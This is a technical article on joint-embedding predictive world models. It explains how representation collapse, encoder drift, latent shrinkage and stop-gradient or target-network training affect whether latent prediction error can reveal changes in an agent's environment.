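# Encoder Drift and Representation Collapse as Confounds for Latent-Space Prediction Error

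## Latent prediction error as a sign that the environment has changed

A world model is a learned model that forecasts what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. Many current world models forecast in a compressed space instead of generating the next image. Such a model has an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation into a vector of features called the latent, and a predictor, a second network that forecasts the next latent from the current latent and an action. Training the two together, so that the agent forecasts its own future latents, is called self-predictive learning. Much recent work concerns one family of these models, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes both the context and the target and predicts the target's latent instead of its pixels.

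Latent prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the observation that followed. It serves as a training loss, and it can also be used to detect changes in the environment. *LeMémoire* (2026), which describes a JEPA with a memory of its own past transitions, treats the gap between predicted and observed outcomes as evidence about the world the agent is currently in. But this detection can fail without any visible sign. The encoder may have discarded the information that would show the change (collapse), or it may have continued training, so that the same observation now gets a different latent (encoder drift).

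### A door that stops opening

Suppose an agent in a small grid world has opened a locked door thousands of times by picking up the key, walking to the door and giving the command to open. Then the door stops opening, whether or not the agent has the key.

Each step supplies a transition: an observation o_t, an action a_t and the observation o_(t+1) that followed. The encoder computes z_t = enc(o_t), and the latent prediction error for the step is

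‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖²

Before the fault, the predictor forecasts the latent of an open doorway, the next observation shows an open doorway, and the error is small. After the fault, the predictor makes the same forecast, but the next observation shows a shut door. The error jumps if the latents of open and shut doors are some distance apart.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a 15-million-parameter JEPA with this squared error plus one further term, then use the mismatch between forecast and outcome to measure surprise. When they teleported objects to random places partway through a trajectory, surprise spiked in all three of their simulated environments. An abrupt change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, later found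 that recolouring did raise the same model's error while the simulated physics stayed fixed, which makes the contrast between the two changes less clear.

Doors are a common example in this literature. *NovGrid* (2022), a software kit for changing the rules of a grid world mid-run, includes doors that lock, unlock or start to require a different key. The broken door comes from Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. They trained an agent with the world model DreamerV2, moved it to a copy of the grid where the door no longer opens even with the key, and recorded 300 episodes there without retraining it. DreamerV2 predicts a probability distribution over latents, so their score is a divergence between the distribution computed from the history alone and the one computed from the history and the new image. On the broken door,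 this score reached an AUC of 0.939. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen step after the change scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary step.) Decoding both distributions into images and comparing them pixel by pixel gave an AUC of 0.784.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that changes of this kind are not directly observable. An agent that never tries the door again gets no prediction error from it, whatever its encoder is like. The argument below assumes that the agent does try it again.

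A high error can also be hard to interpret. One failed attempt to open a door may mean that the door is broken or that it jammed once, and *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) observes that a single large error generally cannot settle which. Alarm thresholds also transfer poorly between scenes. Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball above either a solid platform or a gap, set a threshold for a large pretrained video model on 24 separate scenes, and found that it flagged about 69% of the physically lawful clips as violations. A false alarm at least gives someone a reason to investigate, whereas collapse and drift do harm by producing a low error that makes the environment seem unchanged.

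### Why people forecast latents, and what it costs

Pixel prediction error covers everything in the image, including changes that don't matter to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict the position of every leaf, so the pixel error stays high indefinitely, even though the leaves make no difference to the agent. If there were a tree outside the window of the room with the door, its leaves might produce more pixel error than the door ever would. An encoder that discards the leaves but keeps the door yields an error that stays low until the door breaks.

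A typical small JEPA compresses a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, into a latent of 192 numbers. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used prediction error as a reward for exploring, and wanted features that are compact, sufficient (keeping the important information) and stable (not changing during training). Pixels are sufficient and stable, but they performed badly in every environment in the comparison, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Learned features are compact, but they are not stable while the encoder trains, and their sufficiency depends on the training method.

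*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that a latent is better when it preserves what its role requires, and that preserving more does not in itself make it better. This criterion works well for planning, where the task determines what matters. Designing a latent for monitoring is harder because nobody knows in advance which feature of the world will change.

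There is a second cost, and it matters more here. A camera supplies the target of a pixel forecast, and no amount of training alters the picture it took. The encoder supplies the target of a latent forecast, and the training that improves the predictor can alter the encoder as well. Hristov and colleagues write the score in general form as

S(x, a) = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

where f_C encodes the context, f_T encodes the target, p is the predictor and d is a distance. Apart from the raw video x and the actions a, everything that d compares comes out of the model. The score therefore measures "prediction difficulty in the chosen representation", and it can fall for two quite different reasons: the forecasts got better, or the targets got easier. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) describes the second route as a shortcut, in which the model lowers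 its loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict. At the extreme, an encoder that assigns the same latent to every observation has an error of exactly zero, and Maes and colleagues state that the squared error, used as the only loss, leads there.

### An error with no fixed unit

Even an encoder that discards nothing can make the error as small as one likes. Take a trained model and multiply every latent by 0.01. Adjust the predictor to match, so that it scales its input up by 100, computes as before and scales its output down again:

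enc′(o) = 0.01 · enc(o)

pred′(z, a) = 0.01 · pred(100 · z, a)

If the latents and the model's predictions of them are all divided by 100, the squared prediction error becomes 10,000 times smaller, even though the model has learned nothing and the environment has not changed. The new latents carry the same information as the old ones, which can be recovered by multiplying by 100. Pixel error can't shrink this way because the camera fixes the brightness scale.

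Training pushes towards this shrinkage unless something prevents it. *Video Extrapolation with an Invertible Linear Embedding* (2019) identified the squared scale factor in such a loss as a pressure towards smaller latents. Shrinkage makes the reported error misleadingly low and can also weaken the gradient that trains the predictor. In the linear model that *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) analyses, this gradient falls with the square of the latents' scale, so latents at a hundredth of the scale give a ten-thousandth of the gradient.

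A raw prediction error means little outside its own latent space, as results from real models show. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture separately on four simulated tasks and measured its error on each with the rules unchanged. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a set position, the error was 1.274, and the agent succeeded in every test episode. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the error was 0.105, and the agent never fully succeeded. When they changed the physics of PushT so that the block slid off at a right angle to the push, the error rose to 0.321, about a quarter of the error on the unchanged Reacher. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the scale of the latents may not explain the whole gap. But no single threshold on the raw error would work for both tasks, because one low enough to detect the change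 in PushT would also flag the unchanged Reacher. Zhang and colleagues also warn against comparing the magnitudes.

### The argument from a low error

Someone who monitors the agent sees a low error at the door and concludes that the door still works. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The latent contains the feature that changed.
2. The spread of the latents has not shrunk.
3. The same encoder produced the baseline and the current error.
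4. The predictor has not already relearned.

Let D be the distance between the latents of the open doorway and the shut door, and let r be the distance by which the predictor misses when the door opens normally, with D larger than r. The baseline error is r². When the door fails to open, the forecast still lies within r of the open-doorway latent, so by the triangle inequality it lies at least D − r from the shut-door latent, and the error is at least (D − r)². With D = 3 and r = 0.2, the baseline error is 0.04 and the error when the door fails to open is at least 7.84, or 196 times the baseline.

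Premise 1 is that D is above zero, and premise 2 is that D has kept its size. Premise 3 makes the two errors comparable. Premise 4 is that the model still predicts an open doorway. Collapse violates premises 1 and 2, drift violates premise 3, and premise 4 fails through ordinary learning. Collapse and drift overlap a little, because the latents can shrink after the baseline is taken only if the encoder has changed. Such shrinkage violates both premise 2 and premise 3.

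The DreamerV2 experiment met all four premises, largely because of how it was set up. DreamerV2's training also requires its latents to reconstruct the image, which makes premises 1 and 2 more likely to hold. Nobody updated the agent after the door broke, which ensures that premises 3 and 4 hold. The experiment's AUC of 0.939 is therefore good evidence about a frozen agent trained this way, but weak evidence about one that keeps training.

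If premise 1 fails, open and shut doors share a latent, so D is zero and the broken door gives the same prediction error as the working one, 0.04, even if the latent encodes everything else correctly. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) uses a linear model to show how this can happen. When the loss can adjust the encoder through the target, it penalizes variance that the predictor cannot forecast. Features that are hard to predict shrink, and they can disappear when the latent has too few dimensions to hold everything.

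For premise 2, we apply the factor of 0.01 to the door after taking the baseline. The broken door now produces an error of 0.000784, about a fiftieth of what the working door produced before. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, report a case of the same size in a real model. When they removed the term that keeps LeWorldModel's latents spread out, the latents collapsed, and prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude while the agent's success rate fell on every task. Dividing the error by the variance of the latents corrects for uniform shrinkage, but not for shrinkage in only the direction that encodes the door.

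Premise 3 concerns the comparison between the current error and the baseline. A baseline of 0.04 from last month's encoder and an error of 0.03 from today's are distances in two different spaces, so the lower number need not mean a better prediction. Burda and colleagues distinguished changes in the error that occur because the predictor is learning from those that occur because the features are changing. They regarded the first as intrinsic to the method and wanted to minimize the second. For a monitor, the second can be worse than noise. If the encoder keeps training after the door breaks, it may learn features that the door doesn't affect, and the monitor could then miss the break.

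The first of those reasons is premise 4. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and let only the predictor learn after a change of rules. In one test, set in a two-room world, the change rotated the agent's movement commands by up to 75 degrees, depending on its position. The prediction error was 0.116 in the original world, 1.485 in the altered world before the predictor adapted, and 0.022 there after 500 episodes. The error therefore ended below its old baseline even though the rules were still different. The adaptation had worked, and the agent's planning score had recovered from 0.21 to 0.80. A monitor that kept the history of the error would have recorded the jump, but one that read only the latest value after adaptation would not have detected the change. How long the jump lasts depends on how fast the predictor learns, and *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that updates on every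 new transition before it plans the next move.

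## How an encoder can make prediction trivially easy

The predictor never has to forecast what the encoder leaves out, so training works against the first two assumptions used to interpret a low error, namely that the latent contains the feature that changed and that the latents have kept their spread. The resulting collapse takes three forms. Measuring how much the latents vary, which is the usual check, detects only two of them.

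### Complete, dimensional and selective collapse

Take the latents z of many observations and let μ be their mean. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ]

For a latent of 192 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ is 192 × 192. Its eigenvalues are the variances along 192 perpendicular directions, and they add up to the total variance.

In complete collapse, the encoder maps every observation to nearly the same latent, so every eigenvalue is close to zero. In dimensional collapse, a few eigenvalues are sizeable and the rest are close to zero, so the latents vary along only a few directions. In selective collapse, the eigenvalues look normal, but the latent omits a particular feature of the world, so two observations that differ only in that feature get the same latent.

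A toy encoder shows how these differ. Suppose three features of a room vary independently: whether the door is open, whether the lamp is on, and which of two pictures hangs on the wall. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The latent holds only two numbers.

| Latent | Kind of collapse | Covariance matrix (by rows) | Eigenvalues | Distance between open and shut door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
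| (door, lamp) | none | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | complete | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (door, door) | dimensional | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 2.83 |
| (lamp, picture) | selective | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The dimensionally collapsed latent separates open from shut doors better than the healthy one does. The selectively collapsed latent has exactly the same covariance matrix, Σ, as the healthy one and can't separate them at all. Σ shows how far the latents spread and in how many directions, but not which facts those directions encode.

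### The constant encoder

The earlier claim that a constant encoder has zero error takes one line to prove. Let enc(o) = z₀ for every observation, and let the predictor return its input whatever the action. The loss is then

‖pred(z₀, a) − z₀‖² = ‖z₀ − z₀‖² = 0

and no squared distance can be lower. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, a JEPA that learns short readable equations for how its latents move, points out that z₀ can be any vector. What defines the collapse is the lack of variation, and the constant need not be zero.

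Training might still never find this solution, so it takes an experiment to show that it does. Min and colleagues provide one in the control described earlier, where they trained LeWorldModel without its regularizer, the extra loss term that keeps the latents spread out. They measured the error five model steps ahead, or 25 steps in the environment. It fell to between 1.8 and 2.5 in a million across four tasks. Planning got much worse:

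| Task | Success, collapsed model | Success, healthy model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a block onto a target) | 2% | 92% |
| TwoRoom (reach a spot, possibly in the other room) | 40% | 88% |
| Reacher (move a jointed arm to a set position) | 18% | 55.6% |
| Cube (pick up and place a cube) | 48% | 74% |

Shrinkage alone can't explain these drops. The planner ranks candidate action sequences by the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent, and dividing every latent by 100 doesn't change that ranking, barring rounding error. The collapsed models must have lost something the ranking depends on. They still succeeded in 40% and 48% of episodes on two tasks, probably because nearly arbitrary actions often suffice there.

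Min and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the evaluations differed in size. Most models ran for 50 episodes with one random seed, but the healthy Reacher model was later re-evaluated with five seeds. With 50 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The 90-point drop on PushT is far larger than that, but the 26-point drop on Cube is less certain.

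Huang produced the same failure on a smaller scale with a simulated pendulum. The encoder received noisy observations of 32 numbers, generated from the pendulum's angle and speed, and compressed them to two latent coordinates. With the terms that protect the representation, the less variable coordinate had a standard deviation of 1.087, and the prediction error was 0.00058. Without them, the standard deviation was 0.0137 and the error was about 1,400 times lower. In all three runs, the learned equation of motion set both rates of change to zero, which describes a pendulum that never moves. In another control, the encoder started out constant and stayed constant, and the error was 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

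Huang notes that this was not a clean ablation, because the collapsed runs were also trained without the loss on multi-step forecasts. Their latents may also have kept some trace of the pendulum at a tiny scale, since the standard deviation was 0.0137 rather than zero. But the low error certainly didn't reflect better forecasts, because as a share of the latents' total variance it was higher in the collapsed runs (0.064%) than in the regularized ones (0.024%).

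Dimensional collapse also occurs in practice. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained models on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm videos whose scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. In all eight runs without the regularizer, the latents ended up using between 1 and 14 of the 384 directions, by a standard estimate. Plans made with these models scored worse than leaving the arm still.

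### An encoder that reads only the wallpaper

Checking the variance of the latents reveals the failures above. Failure is harder to detect when the latents vary a great deal but none of that variation reflects what happens in the world.

Suppose the agent with the key trains in thousands of rooms, a new one each episode, and every room has its own wallpaper. The encoder turns the wallpaper into 192 numbers and ignores everything else. The wallpaper stays the same throughout an episode, so z_(t+1) = z_t, and a predictor that returns its input has zero error.

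The spread of the latents does not reveal this. If the wallpapers are varied enough, the latents can follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so that Σ is the identity matrix and all 192 eigenvalues are 1. The average squared distance between the latents of two random rooms is then 384. Dividing the error by the total variance gives 0/192, which is still zero.

When the door breaks, the predictor still forecasts the latent for the room's wallpaper. The wallpaper hasn't changed, so the error stays at zero. It would also stay at zero if the key vanished, the left and right commands were swapped, or gravity reversed. Only a change of wallpaper in the middle of an episode could raise it.

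Zhang, Terver and colleagues prove that no regularizer of a common type can rule this encoder out. The type includes every penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of single latents, pooled without regard to time, and LeWorldModel's regularizer is of this type in its ideal form. The proof constructs the encoder:

1. A single frame is enough to identify the background, so the encoder can turn each background into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
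2. A suitable function of such a number can produce any distribution of latents, including the one for which the penalty is zero.
3. The background is constant within an episode, so a predictor that returns its input makes no errors.

The construction assumes infinitely many backgrounds. With a large finite number, the match is only approximate, but the difference is too small for a regularizer computed on a small batch to detect. With a single background, the construction fails because an encoder that uses only the background produces the same output for every input, which the regularizer penalizes.

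As with the constant encoder, the existence of this solution doesn't show that training reaches it. An encoder that tracked a perfectly controllable arm would also reach zero error, since the arm's next position follows from its current position and the action, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two training will find. In the DROID experiments, the encoder ended up representing the background every time. Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained fifteen models, with the regularizer at five strengths and no term to preserve information about actions. In all fifteen, replacing the true actions with those of another episode eventually changed the forecasts by less than 5%. In every run longer than 50 epochs, only 0.8% to 1.6% of the variance was within episodes, and the rest distinguished one scene from another.

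The variety of the training scenes seems to matter most. Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the latent variance on DROID but only 28% on Cube, where the scene barely varies, and the Cube models needed no extra term. Much of the published evidence on small JEPAs comes from simulations with a fixed camera and background, where this kind of collapse is less likely. An agent trained across many homes is more exposed to it than one trained in a single room.

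The problem predates these models. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a dot moving over a noisy background, with the dot's displacement as the action, and then tried to read the dot's position from the latents. When the noise changed in every frame, the JEPAs matched or outperformed models that reconstruct pixels. When the noise changed only between sequences, the JEPAs failed, while the reconstruction models still worked except at the highest noise levels.

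Sobal and colleagues explained the failure by describing an encoder that copies the fixed noise into the latent. Its prediction loss is zero, and so are the penalties on low variance and correlated dimensions that are meant to prevent collapse. They connected this to slow feature analysis, a 2002 method that deliberately looks for a signal's slowest-changing features. Their experiments used only toy data, but they suggested that a model trained on dash-cam video might learn the clouds and ignore the traffic.

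Later work supports them. *H-JEPA* extends their argument from Gaussian noise to backgrounds of any kind. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) repeats the fixed-noise test on LeWorldModel in a simulated robot scene. At a noise strength of 0.5, the model learned none of the dynamics, and a linear readout could not recover the position of the gripper or the block. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) notes that video-learning researchers have met similar problems under names such as background bias and shortcut learning.

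### Latents that leave out what the agent does

Selective collapse can happen without a static background. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent acts on it. Across pairs of observations, the rank correlation between the distance separating the latents and the distance a ball had moved was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The latents were well spread, but the distances between them didn't reflect the movement of the only object the agent controls. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder lazy, to distinguish it from a collapsed one.

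Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of episodes, compared with 92.4% when training also required the latents to encode the balls' positions. These planning results matter because the correlation is weak evidence by itself. It was only 0.01 for LeWorldModel on Reacher and 0.02 on Cube, yet planning succeeded in 84.8% and 66.4% of episodes. A latent can hold a feature in directions that contribute little to the overall distance. This is still a problem for a monitor that uses prediction error, because that error is also a distance and the feature barely affects it.

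The predictor receives the action and could forecast the red ball's movement, so it is not obvious why the ball should drop out of the latent. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Keeping a feature in the latent lowers the loss to the extent that the feature reduces uncertainty about the future latent. A persistent visual feature does this directly because its value doesn't change. The position of a controlled object helps only after the predictor has learned how state and action combine, and until then the training signal is weaker. The usual penalties don't compensate for this because they don't depend on which action produced a transition.

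The loss of information is often partial. Qiao and colleagues tried the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 states in TwoRoom and checked whether actions with very different physical results also had very different predicted results. The rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for their own model, which has to recover the action from the change in the latent. LeWorldModel still reached its goal in 88.4% of ordinary TwoRoom episodes, so a model can perform well on a task even if its latent represents the effects of actions rather poorly.

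In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) traced individual failures to the encoder or the predictor. In one Cube episode, LeWorldModel's plan left the cube 10 cm from the goal, while another candidate plan would have brought it within 1.5 cm. The researchers ran both plans in the simulator and encoded the actual outcomes. The worse outcome was closer to the goal in latent space, with a cost of 207 against 345 for the better one. This comparison used no forecasts, so the error came from the encoder. In a second episode, the encoder ranked the actual outcomes correctly but the forecasts reversed the order, so the failure came from the predictor and not from selective collapse. Over many comparisons on Cube, the latents misordered physical states 45.5% of the time.

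Randomness adds to the pressure to drop features. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, study JEPAs trained on text, where one context allows many continuations. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the continuations' latents, and the encoder can lower the loss further by moving those latents closer together. A door that sticks half the time, with no visible cause, would have the same effect. If the latents for the open and shut door are 3 apart, the best prediction is the midpoint, which is always off by 1.5, for a squared error of 2.25. Halving the distance cuts the error to 0.56, and merging the two latents removes it. This loss therefore pushes the unreliable parts of a world out of the latent, and those may well be the parts most likely to fail outright.

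### When dropping information does no harm

An encoder can still be right to discard information. Zeng and colleagues also found that LeWorldModel's encoder discards too little. Changes in brightness, colour or texture moved its latents enough to make 19.6% of the previously correct physical comparisons on Cube wrong.

*H-JEPA* shows how much a planner can gain from dropping detail. The model stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels keep the robot's position but lose the pose of its legs, which is hard to predict over long horizons. With three levels, planning success rose from 18% to 73%. Part of the gain came from the coarser latents, since measuring the distance to the goal in a higher level's space helped even when the planner used only the lowest level's forecasts. But if one knee joint seized, the error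 at the top level could reflect this only through its effect on where the robot goes, and might not reflect it at all if the other legs compensated.

Whether losing information is harmful therefore depends on which changes someone needs to notice. In the bound from the door example, the guaranteed error, (D − r)², exceeds the baseline of r² whenever D, the distance the change moves the latent, is more than twice the predictor's usual miss, r. With r = 0.2, any change that moves the latent by more than 0.4 is certain to raise the error above the baseline of 0.04. A change that moves it by 0.3 guarantees an error of only 0.01, so it may pass unnoticed even though the latent contains it. An encoder can discard any information as long as every change that matters still moves the latent by more than 2r.

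Whether an encoder keeps enough information depends on what that information is needed for. Sobal and colleagues also trained models on scenes with three dots: one stationary, one moved by the agent and one moving at random. They could locate the stationary dot from the JEPA's latents with an error of 0.066, but the error for the controlled dot was 0.277, no better than the 0.235 from guessing. A model trained to infer the agent's actions had the reverse pattern, with errors of 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for the stationary one. That model would be the one to use for checking whether the agent's controls still work, while the JEPA would be better for detecting whether a stationary object has been moved.

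A monitor's list can always grow, and it can't be completed from the training data. Qiao and colleagues observe that the prediction loss does not require an encoder to distinguish two states that lead to the same predicted futures under the actions seen in training. If red and blue keys both opened every door during training, the encoder could merge the two colours without increasing the loss. If the locks later accepted only blue keys, the error would rise at the doors, but the predictor could not learn which keys still worked, and the failures would look random.

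## Stop-gradients and target networks

A constant encoder has zero error because the encoder supplies both the predictor's inputs and its targets. Two common training rules reduce the loss's influence on those targets. A stop-gradient treats the target latent as a constant during each update. A target network is a second encoder that supplies the targets, and its weights are usually a slowly updated average of the trained encoder's weights. Both rules often prevent complete collapse, but the encoder keeps changing during training, and neither rule determines which features it learns.

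### Two routes from the loss to the encoder

Write θ for the encoder's weights and e for the gap between forecast and target:

e = pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1), where z_t = enc_θ(o_t) and z_(t+1) = enc_θ(o_(t+1))

The weights affect the loss ‖e‖² through both latents. Training can change the context latent z_t so that the forecast moves towards the target, or change the target latent z_(t+1) so that the target moves towards the forecast. The gradient has one term for each route:

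∇‖e‖² = 2 (∂pred/∂θ)ᵀ e − 2 (∂z_(t+1)/∂θ)ᵀ e

A stop-gradient deletes the term containing z_(t+1).

For the door that sticks half the time, the gradient that merges the open and shut latents flows through the target latents. Changing the context latent can't lower the error, because the earlier observation doesn't show whether the door will stick. A stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the targets, so the error stays at 2.25 unless something else moves the latents.

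With a stop-gradient on the targets, the loss no longer pushes them towards the forecasts, but they may well still change because the same weights compute both latents. An update through the context latent also alters the latent that o_(t+1) will get next time.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in software, a stop-gradient leaves the forward computation unchanged and returns a gradient of zero in the backward pass. For a given set of weights, the reported error is therefore the same with or without it. The stop-gradient changes only how training updates the weights. This partial update is called a semi-gradient, a term from reinforcement learning.

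Removing the stop-gradient can cause the representation to collapse. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network called SimSiam on ImageNet photographs. SimSiam encodes two randomly altered versions of a photograph and predicts one latent from the other. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In that run, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value and the outputs became constant.

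Accuracy also fell to 0.1% when Chen and He kept the stop-gradient but removed the predictor. Their loss has two symmetric halves, and each latent is the target in one half and the input in the other. Without a predictor, each half pulls its input straight towards its target, and the two halves together give the same gradient as a loss with no stop-gradient, at half the strength. A predictor fixed at its random starting weights also failed (1.5% accuracy), but for a different reason: the loss stayed high and training did not converge.

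### Target networks

A target network has its own weights, ξ, which follow the encoder's weights after every update:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

The averaging rate τ lies between 0 and 1. The target network is an exact copy of the current encoder when τ is 0, which amounts to a plain stop-gradient, and never changes when τ is 1.

Deep reinforcement learning already used target networks to stabilize value estimates that depend on other value estimates. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) applied the idea to learning image features, in a method called BYOL. The method was motivated by an experiment in which features from a randomly initialized network gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but features from a second network trained to predict the first one's outputs gave 18.8%. If predicting a poor target gives a better encoder, that encoder can supply the next targets, and the process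 can repeat. BYOL makes this replacement gradual by using a moving average of the encoder's weights for the target network.

Bootstrap Your Own Latent compared several averaging rates for the target network. A rate of 1 gave 18.8% accuracy, because the targets never improved. Rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 gave 68.4%, 72.5% and 69.8%. A rate of 0 gave 0.3%. This seems to contradict SimSiam, which also has no averaging but reached 67.7%.

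The predictor probably explains the difference. When Grill and colleagues removed the target network but raised the predictor's learning rate, accuracy recovered to 66.5%. Computing the best linear predictor afresh for each batch gave 52.5%. They suggested that the slow average mainly keeps the predictor close to optimal, since a predictor can track targets that change slowly. Chen and He likewise concluded that averaging may improve accuracy but isn't what prevents collapse.

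Agents soon adopted the same methods. SPR, introduced in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), learns to play Atari games while predicting its own latents. As *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it, SPR encodes the current state, applies a transition model repeatedly to predict several steps ahead, and compares each prediction with the output of an averaged target encoder. In one variant, the gradient could flow through the targets, which allowed the encoder to "learn to make its representations more predictable". When training included random image alterations, SPR performed best at an averaging rate of 0, so a self-predictive agent may well have no slow copy of its encoder.

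### Why the features keep their size

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain mathematically why the combination of a stop-gradient and a good predictor prevents collapse. They study a world with finitely many states, in which the agent follows a fixed policy, so that a table of probabilities gives the next state y from the current state x. The encoder is a matrix Φ with one row per state, and that row is the state's latent. If x is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 elsewhere, the latent is Φᵀx. The predictor is a matrix P, and the error is

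e = PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy

The analysis makes two assumptions about training. The predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, and the encoder follows the semi-gradient in continuous time, meaning in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, the matrix ΦᵀΦ never changes. The proof is short:

1. The best predictor leaves no error that a linear function of the latent could remove, so E[Φᵀx eᵀ] = 0. The forecasts are linear functions of the latent, so the error is orthogonal to them as well.
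2. The semi-gradient moves the encoder according to dΦ/dt = −2 E[x eᵀ] Pᵀ.
3. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −2 E[Φᵀx eᵀ] Pᵀ, which is zero by step 1.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) plus its transpose, so it is zero too.

Each column of Φ is one feature, a vector with one value per state. The diagonal of ΦᵀΦ holds the squared lengths of these vectors, and the other entries determine the angles between them. Training can therefore rotate the set of features, but it can't shorten them or make two different features the same.

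The same algebra shows what happens if the gradient also flows through the target. That route adds 2 E[y eᵀ] to dΦ/dt. Since Φᵀy equals the forecast minus e, and the forecast is orthogonal to e, the result is

d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = −4 E[e eᵀ]

The features now shrink in exactly the directions where the predictions are wrong, and their total squared length decreases at a rate equal to four times the loss. They stop shrinking only when the error is zero, either because the remaining features are perfectly predictable or because all the features have shrunk to zero.

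Tang and colleagues tested both conditions on 100 randomly generated decision processes, small simulated worlds with 20 states each. The encoder had two features, which started at right angles, and the learning rate was 0.001. With the semi-gradient and the best predictor, the features stayed close to perpendicular. Neither condition was enough on its own. The features began to line up when the researchers let the gradient flow through the target, and also when they kept the semi-gradient but added random noise to the predictor.

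### The features can still turn

The theorem guarantees that the features keep their size and independence, but not that they represent any particular facts. Here ΦᵀΦ measures the features' size. Tang and colleagues call it a covariance matrix, but unlike the Σ of the toy encoders above, it doesn't subtract the mean. A feature with the same nonzero value in every state therefore has positive length in ΦᵀΦ but no variance in Σ. ΦᵀΦ also weights every state equally, however often the agent visits it.

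Suppose a draught blows a door open or shut, with a 10% chance of switching at each step, and the latent is a single number that starts at 1 for the open door and 0 for the shut one. At first, the best predictor multiplies the latent by 0.9, and the average squared error is 0.095. Under Tang and colleagues' dynamics, the two latents move until both are about 0.71. Their squares add up to 1 throughout, as the theorem requires, but the open and shut doors end up with the same latent and the error falls to zero.

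That is complete collapse by the definition used here, and it occurs even though both conditions of the theorem hold. Larger latents are much safer. If the features start out independent and all states are equally common, subtracting the mean can remove only one direction, so a latent of 192 numbers still varies along at least 191.

Those directions may be the wrong ones, though. When the transition probabilities are symmetric, Tang and colleagues prove that training never lowers a score that is highest for the features whose next value is, on average, the largest multiple of their current value. Wallpaper that stays the same throughout an episode has a multiple of exactly 1, the largest possible. If there are more rooms than latent dimensions, an encoder that records only the room can therefore reach the highest possible score. Training may not reach that score, and Tang and colleagues give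 an example where it gets stuck at a lower one, but the theory gives no reason to expect the encoder to represent the door rather than the wallpaper.

The theorem is therefore of limited help to someone monitoring an agent for changes. It supports the premise that the latents keep their spread, with the exception just described, but not the premise that they contain the feature that changed, or that the same encoder produced the baseline and the current error. Rotation is a form of encoder drift, and it can make the encoder lose information about a door that has just broken.

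### Beyond small linear worlds

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to forecasts that depend on actions, to agents that see only part of the state, and to averaged targets. The proof covers averaged targets because it requires the update to treat the targets as constants but does not depend on how they were produced.

Ni and colleagues repeated the test of two perpendicular features on two classic control problems, with 100 random seeds. The features' similarity was several orders of magnitude smaller when the target was detached (a plain stop-gradient) or averaged than when the gradient could flow through it.

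Their larger experiments used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In simulated robots with 50-dimensional latents, they estimated how many independent directions the latents used. The latents started with all 50, but when the gradient flowed through the target, the count fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. The latents lost fewer directions with either detached or averaged targets.

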